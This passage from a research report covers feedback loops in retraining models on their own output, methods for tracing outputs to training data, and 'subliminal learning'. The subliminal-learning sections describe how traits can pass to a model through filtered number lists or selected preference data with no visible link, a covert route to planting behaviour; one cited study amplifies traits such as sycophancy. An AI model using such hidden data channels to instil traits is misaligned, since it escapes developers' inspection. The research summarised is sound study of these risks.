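People seldom publish everything a model gives them. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and users choose which to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove that repeatedly retraining a model on such choices moves it towards whatever the users prefer. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, each round has this effect:

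p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · exp(r(x))

Here r(x) is the reward, as in the formula for preference training. After t rounds, the model is the same as one produced by preference training with β = 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1. In the earlier example of preference training, a 55% preference for bullet points raised their share from 30% to 76% at that value. Repeated selection has the same effect, though nobody trains a reward model or sets out to change the style.

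The effect is slower when users have fewer outputs to choose from. With two at a time, the same preference would raise the share from 30% to about 54% in ten rounds, and eventually to 100%. If half of the training data in every round came from the original text instead, the share would level off at about 32%. (These figures assume that each model copies its training data perfectly.)

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the effect in an image generator trained on ten classes of small pictures. As the researchers retrained it on selected outputs, it produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest preference score. Retraining on selected outputs shifts a model toward what the curators prefer, so it makes the output more accurate only if they prefer accuracy.

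### What happens in experiments

In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare events first and move further from the original data with each generation. They called this model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data. Their setup is more realistic in this respect, since old web text stays in archives when new text arrives.

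Collapse is a general loss of quality and variety, and a bias could grow without it. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for this in a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, the model wrote its own versions, keeping the first 30 tokens of each biography, and the researchers trained it on those versions.

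To measure bias, they gave the model new human-written biographies and asked it to choose between two professions for each. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the differences into one score. The score rose from 13.2 percentage points to 19.4. The model's accuracy for male nurses went from 9 points below its accuracy for female nurses to 43 points below. When the researchers kept training on the human biographies instead, the overall score stayed between 11 and 13, so repeated training alone does not explain the rise.

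Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, because the gender gap rose to 15.8 while the score on a general knowledge test barely changed. After five rounds, the knowledge score had fallen from 42% to 32%. It also fell to 35% when the training text was human-written, so most of the drop came from training repeatedly on a narrow set of biographies.

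The results were less consistent when the model wrote biographies from scratch after seeing three human examples. The gender gap rose to 18.8 in two rounds, then fell back to 13.5. By then the knowledge score was 25%, no better than guessing, so the model may have looked less biased only because it was breaking down. The figures seem to come from single runs, and some are very noisy. Between the fourth and fifth rounds of the main experiment, the gap for fashion models went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's.

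*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found much less amplification. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples to give them one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first model's output, another fresh copy on the second model's output, and so on. An AI judge scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification.

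When the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs met this standard. When they answered users' questions, amplification was also rare and fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in a model that started with 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth round in one that started with 26. With more data, traits could stay about the same for 20 rounds. Amplification usually made the text worse, and one of the superstitious models ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

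Traits grew reliably under direct preference optimization when each round continued from the previous model. Each model was trained to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when every round started from the original model instead.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied the structure of language rather than bias or personality. The researchers trained Llama 2 and Mistral on 50,000 passages of machine-written text in each of ten generations, starting from the original base model each time. One of the measures was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. This fits iterated learning theory, which predicts that language first becomes more regular and then too simple to express much when nothing rewards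 clear communication.

They also tried discarding 30% of each generation's text. Discarding the passages that scored worst on tests such as question answering and summarising prevented the decline, but discarding passages at random did not. This result comes from real language models and agrees with Riis's finding that selection for quality can preserve structure.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Each round starts from | Result |
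|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues, continued biographies | Previous model | Gender gap rises from 13.2 to 19.4 |
| Proskurina and colleagues, continued biographies | Same earlier model | Gap rises to 17.5 at once, then shows no clear trend |
| Guo and colleagues, no filter | Same base model | Structure improves, then declines |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | Same base model | Traits grow in 12 of 270 runs |
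| Roe and colleagues, preference training | Previous model | Traits usually grow |
| Roe and colleagues, preference training | Same original model | Traits seldom grow |

Starting each round from the previous model makes amplification more likely, because changes to the parameters can accumulate. Roe and colleagues' preference experiments show this most clearly, since they tested the same traits with and without doing this. Their training also rewarded the model for moving away from the original, so it involved selection as well as training on model output.

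When Proskurina and colleagues restarted from an earlier model each time, most of the increase in the gap for continued biographies came in the first round. This looks more like a one-time amplification than a growing feedback loop. But for biographies written from scratch, the gap kept rising slowly, from 16.4 to 18.9.

The base model's existing tendencies may explain another part of the difference. The Qwen model already had a gender gap of 10.3 before it was trained on any biographies, while Roe and colleagues chose traits they first had to teach. If a chain tends to return to the base model's prior, the taught traits should fade and the stereotypes should persist. The traits that lasted for 20 rounds do not necessarily contradict this, because a chain returns to the prior more slowly when each model gets enough data to copy its predecessor accurately.

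The sampling settings are a simpler possible cause of the decline in Guo and colleagues' experiment. They generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least probable tokens at each step, so every generation lost rare forms systematically as well as by chance. They also tested other temperatures, but the main result does not separate the effects of learning from those of sampling.

The studies also set different standards for success. Roe and colleagues would not have counted a six-point rise, like the one in the gender gap, as amplification, although the two scales are not comparable. Measuring gender bias using their design, with several runs per condition, would more fairly test whether the two studies disagree.

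All three studies fine-tuned existing models on small amounts of text. Training a new model from random parameters on a mixture of old and new web pages is closer to the setups where skews seldom compounded, because the parameters do not carry over and the original text remains. Skews did compound in the setups closer to repeatedly updating the same chatbot on users' ratings of its latest answers.

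### People as part of the loop

People can pick up a model's biases and pass them on in their own writing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. People answered "sad" slightly more often. An AI system trained on their answers showed a stronger bias towards "sad", and new participants who saw its answers became more likely to say "sad". The system's answers influenced participants more than other people's answers did, and participants often did not realise how much the system had influenced them.

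In another of their experiments, people saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, most of whom were white men. Afterwards, when asked to pick the financial manager from a set of faces, they were more likely to choose a white man. These were short laboratory tasks, so they do not show how long such effects last or whether they influence what people publish.

Some evidence suggests that language models have changed people's vocabulary. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. Speech is better evidence than writing, because a chatbot may have produced a written text directly. But some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, and the words were already becoming more common before the release, which could account for part of the increase.

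If people's tastes move towards a model's output, their original preferences no longer determine where the training loop settles. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends Ferbach and colleagues' theory to this case and finds that the shift changes where the loop can settle, and that mixing in real data still helps to stabilise it. Text from before 2022 is the safest source of real data because hardly any of it comes from chatbots or their users, but it doesn't cover later events.

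## How far an output can be traced to its sources

If a model says in Chinese that China is a democracy, someone might ask whether the answer came from a particular document, from a kind of source such as state media, or more from a step that shaped the data or the model, such as censorship, filtering or human rating. Each question needs different evidence. Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed to an output, and they have mostly dealt with individual documents.

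### Finding the document

#### Matching text

The simplest way to trace an output is to search the training data for the words it contains. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data. The system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading through the whole corpus for each answer would take far too long, so the system sorts every position in the corpus in advance by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. For each position in an answer, it can then quickly look up the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the corpus. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages, about one for every 20 tokens, and shows up to ten documents containing each. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

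A match proves the words were in the training data, but not that they affected the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the system found documents with the same wording, but the model could have learned the fact from documents that worded it differently. Matching also misses sources the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks the match into short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

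#### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an output's probability would change if one training example counted slightly more. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give the standard formula, which can be written as

IF(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is the training example, and z_test is the output to be traced.
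- ∇L, the gradient, lists how much the loss L on a text changes as each parameter changes.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from one example into the distance the parameters would move before the rest of the data stopped them.

A negative result means that the example made the output more probable. If a model has a single parameter, with gradients of 2 for the example and 3 for the output and a curvature of 4, the influence is −(3 × 2)/4 = −1.5. In a corpus of a million examples, each has a weight of one-millionth, so removing this one would raise the loss on the output by about 0.0000015.

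The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it, which adds error. The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models do not meet these conditions. As a result, the estimates can disagree with the results of actually retraining a model, and they can change with the model's size or the order of its training data.

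#### Retraining without the data

The most direct way to test whether a document influenced an output is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call this the gold standard, but it takes far too much computation for a large model. They did it with a small model trained on two million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. For four generated texts, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 training passages that each of four attribution methods ranked highest, then retrained. The loss on the generated texts rose most when they removed the passages chosen by their own method, which trains the model briefly towards and away from an output, then selects the training passages whose loss differs most between the two versions.

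A test that takes less compute suggests that facts and style need different tracing methods. The researchers trained a model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the output's probability changed. For factual sentences, word matching was the best way to find a single influential passage. For literary style, training on the top 20 passages from the researchers' own method changed the probability by 471%, compared with 98% for that method's top passage alone and 104% for 20 passages found by word matching. Style seems to come from many passages that share few distinctive words with the output.

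Even with unlimited money, noise would make small effects hard to detect by retraining. In the ten small Pythia models, random seeds alone gave stereotype scores a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. If removing one document changed such a score by 0.001 points, researchers would need over 11 million training runs with the document and as many without it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

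### Tests of attribution methods in 2026

Attribution methods are hard to check on a real corpus because nobody knows which documents an output came from. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, avoided this problem by using 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. They trained nine models on the articles and on reworded versions of them, asked questions about the invented facts, and had each method rank the documents most likely to support the answer. A method succeeded if its top ten included the right article or a paraphrase of it. Some decoy documents covered the same topic in similar words but left out or changed the crucial fact.

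| Type of question | Best text-similarity method | The researchers' trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average of all five types | 37.3% | 52.2% |

A method that measured only shared strings of words succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on the two models the paper reports in most detail, probably because the answers were short. The scorer did better partly because it could use the model's internal activity as well as the text.

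These results probably overstate how well the scorer would work in practice. OLMo's corpus has about 900,000 times as many documents as there were invented articles. The scorer also learned from examples whose true sources the researchers knew, and such examples are hard to get for a real corpus. Li and colleagues say that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer.

In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth measured how closely 12 attribution methods agree. The methods use gradients (as influence functions do), the model's internal activity, similarity scores from a separate model, or word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 documents from each dataset with every method.

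Methods that rank documents using different kinds of information mostly disagreed. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity scores. The researchers also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and similarity scores.

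The study did not compare the methods with retraining, so it does not show which ones are wrong. Most of the 1,000 documents probably had little to do with any particular output, so some disagreement about their order is harmless. But agreement was also weak on a measure that gives more weight to the top of each ranking. Schoenegger and Roth warn that such disagreement would let someone in a dispute over data choose whichever method supports their claim.

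### Models designed for tracing

Developers could also make models easier to trace. Ley and colleagues propose a design in which the model's final internal state is a mixture of a few learned patterns, called prototypes, plus a remainder. The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters and uses at most 32 of its 16,384 prototypes for each token. Training pulls every prototype towards real passages. One prototype, for example, is active after phrases like "cultivates in each student a sense of" and makes "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership" more likely.

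Because each token involves so few prototypes, developers can store a short record for every position in the corpus and compare new outputs with these records. In a test on a small model, this method was 470 times as fast as a standard approximation of influence functions. Any loss of accuracy was modest. On one corpus, the largest version matched an ordinary model's average score on seven tests (48.95% and 48.89%), and on another it scored 2.35 points lower.

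The design makes the last step of a prediction easier to inspect, but not the earlier layers that determine which prototypes are active. It also traces single tokens rather than whole answers, and the researchers have not checked its rankings by retraining. A prototype represents many similar passages, so it is more useful for identifying a kind of text than a particular document. When the researchers suppressed 86 prototypes linked to sexual content, the average rating for such content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while text quality stayed the same.

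### What tracing cannot recover

#### Documents that repeat each other

Suppose a model gives a false claim a probability of 99% after training on 10,000 documents that state it. Removing any one document from the training data would leave the probability at 99%, but removing all of them would lower it to 1%. Influence functions also estimate little effect for each document, because once the model has learned the claim, its loss on each one is already low and the gradients are small.

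One could instead average each document's effect over every possible subset of the corpus. If the 10,000 documents were identical, this would credit each with 0.0098 points, so responsibility would still be spread equally among them. It would also take far more retraining.

#### Different histories with the same result

In the invented example at the start of this report, four stages turned an even split between two views into a ratio of 7.5 to 1. Many other combinations of selection weights would produce the same ratio.

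| History | Writing | Publication | Collection | Filtering | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage favours the first view | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Only the filter does | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| The filter favours the second view | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The output alone cannot show which of these happened, or whether people already held the first view 7.5 times as often as the second. A wrong guess could make the imbalance worse. In the third case, a developer who blamed the filter and removed it would double the ratio to 15 to 1.

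Researchers can partly trace a bias to its source when they have records from before and after a stage. Comparing Common Crawl's raw pages with a filtered corpus shows how much the filter contributed, and comparing checkpoints can show when a bias appears during training. Such records usually don't exist for the earlier stages, when people decide what to write and publish.

#### Text that is missing

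Attribution methods rank the documents in a corpus, so they cannot identify one that is absent. Suppose ten teams test a drug. Two find that it works and publish, while the other eight find no effect and never write up their results. A model trained on the two papers outputs the claim that the drug works. A perfect attribution method would trace this claim to two honest papers, but the error comes from the absence of the other eight results. Researchers can often study pages that a filter rejected, because many survive in the raw archive, but they cannot study text that a censor destroyed or that nobody wrote.

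#### Corpora that nobody outside can read

Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what an outsider could do without access to the model itself, but it assumed full access to the training data, because attribution requires documents to rank. An outsider who knew the model's general architecture could train a stand-in on the same data and get useful estimates of which documents influenced an output. If the architecture was unknown, the stand-in failed, even when the researchers also trained it to imitate the real model's answers.

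Even untrained models gave somewhat informative scores. This suggests that the scores partly measure how similar two examples are, rather than what a model learned from them.

### Subliminal learning

A trait can also come from data with no visible connection to it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. This made the student more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal when asked for its own.

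Telling the teacher model to love cats slightly changes which numbers it picks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, that a model's probabilities for unrelated tokens are linked. In the paper's example, raising a model's probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and mentioning "087" can make the model favour owls.

#### When it happens

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Cloud and colleagues found it when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting parameters differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen.

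Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original parameters. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training and in 12.9% when there were none. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

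In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found that subliminal learning requires neither LoRA nor a shared starting point. They trained thousands of small student models on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
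|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can transfer between different models, but the effect is usually weak. The strongest cases often involved training Pythia student models for so long that their general language ability suffered. These experiments covered simple preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in models with 160 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about how often harmful traits spread this way.

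Even when a trait transfers, the student's behaviour may not show which trait the teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also become fonder of animals, cities or colours related to the teacher's favourite, and that this fondness often grows more than their fondness for the favourite itself.

#### Selection without a teacher

Selection alone can have a similar effect. In a preliminary experiment, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, November 2026), the researchers generated lists of random numbers without a teacher model. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's answer about its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists, using the estimates to choose which numbers to skip. This changed which animal the model named.

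Long and Paulo used a simple method related to the influence function to find the cause in the remaining numbers, where no reader could have seen it. The useful numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model with different random seeds, so the estimates have to be computed with the model in question.

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues similarly selected from preference data, keeping the comparisons in which a hidden instruction would have most increased a model's preference for the winning answer. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), training on such a selection strengthens the trait described in the instruction, and the effect carries over to different models. That paper also presents a method that can recover instructions reflecting the hidden trait. The researchers chose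 the data deliberately, so it remains unclear how often an ordinary quality filter has such an effect by accident.

### Testing a whole class of sources

Researchers can often establish the effect of a class of sources even when they cannot trace an output to any single document. In the example of the false claim, removing all 10,000 documents would reveal the full 98-point effect. Noise is also much less of a problem when measuring a whole class. If scores vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1.2 points and removing a class changes the score by 5 points, three training runs with the class and three without it would give a difference about five times its standard error.

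The experiment that trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media worked this way. Tang and colleagues traced a preference in student models back to documents that only the teacher models had trained on. These documents described bears as people's favourite animal. The students learned from the teachers' token probabilities on text that the researchers had screened for mentions of bears. As the researchers removed the statements about bears from more of the teachers' documents, the students' preference weakened, and it almost disappeared when no such statements remained.

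Researchers can also measure the effect of a curation step, such as a filter, by comparing a model trained on filtered pages with one trained on the same amount of unfiltered text from the same archive.

Removing one class of text, such as state media, from a training corpus may change a model's outputs little if other sources, such as ordinary websites, repeat the same claims. Researchers should therefore also test what happens when they add that class to a corpus that lacks those claims. Any text that replaces the removed class needs to match it in topic and length, or the result may reflect those differences. An experiment on an open model can show what effect a class of text can have, but not how much it affected a commercial model with a different corpus and more post-training.

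### What disclosure laws would reveal

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a detailed summary of their training data. Zhang and colleagues also mention American bills from 2023 and 2024 that would require companies to disclose their data sources to government bodies.

A summary of the training data can show that a developer used a certain kind of source, and perhaps roughly how much. This would help outsiders decide which kinds of source to test and build a similar data mixture for an open model. But text matching and influence functions need the documents themselves, so a summary would not let anyone trace an individual answer.

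Even a complete list of websites could mislead a reader about where the text came from. Most of the documents that matched Chinese state media were on sites the reader would have no reason to suspect, such as a machinery manufacturer's.

A summary of what a developer used also leaves out what its filters removed. Developers could fix this without releasing a whole corpus by publishing random samples of the pages that entered each filter and the pages it rejected, along with the totals. Outsiders could then estimate w₄ for any kind of text they could recognise. They could not estimate w₁ or w₂ this way, because developers have no record of what people never wrote or what publishers turned down.
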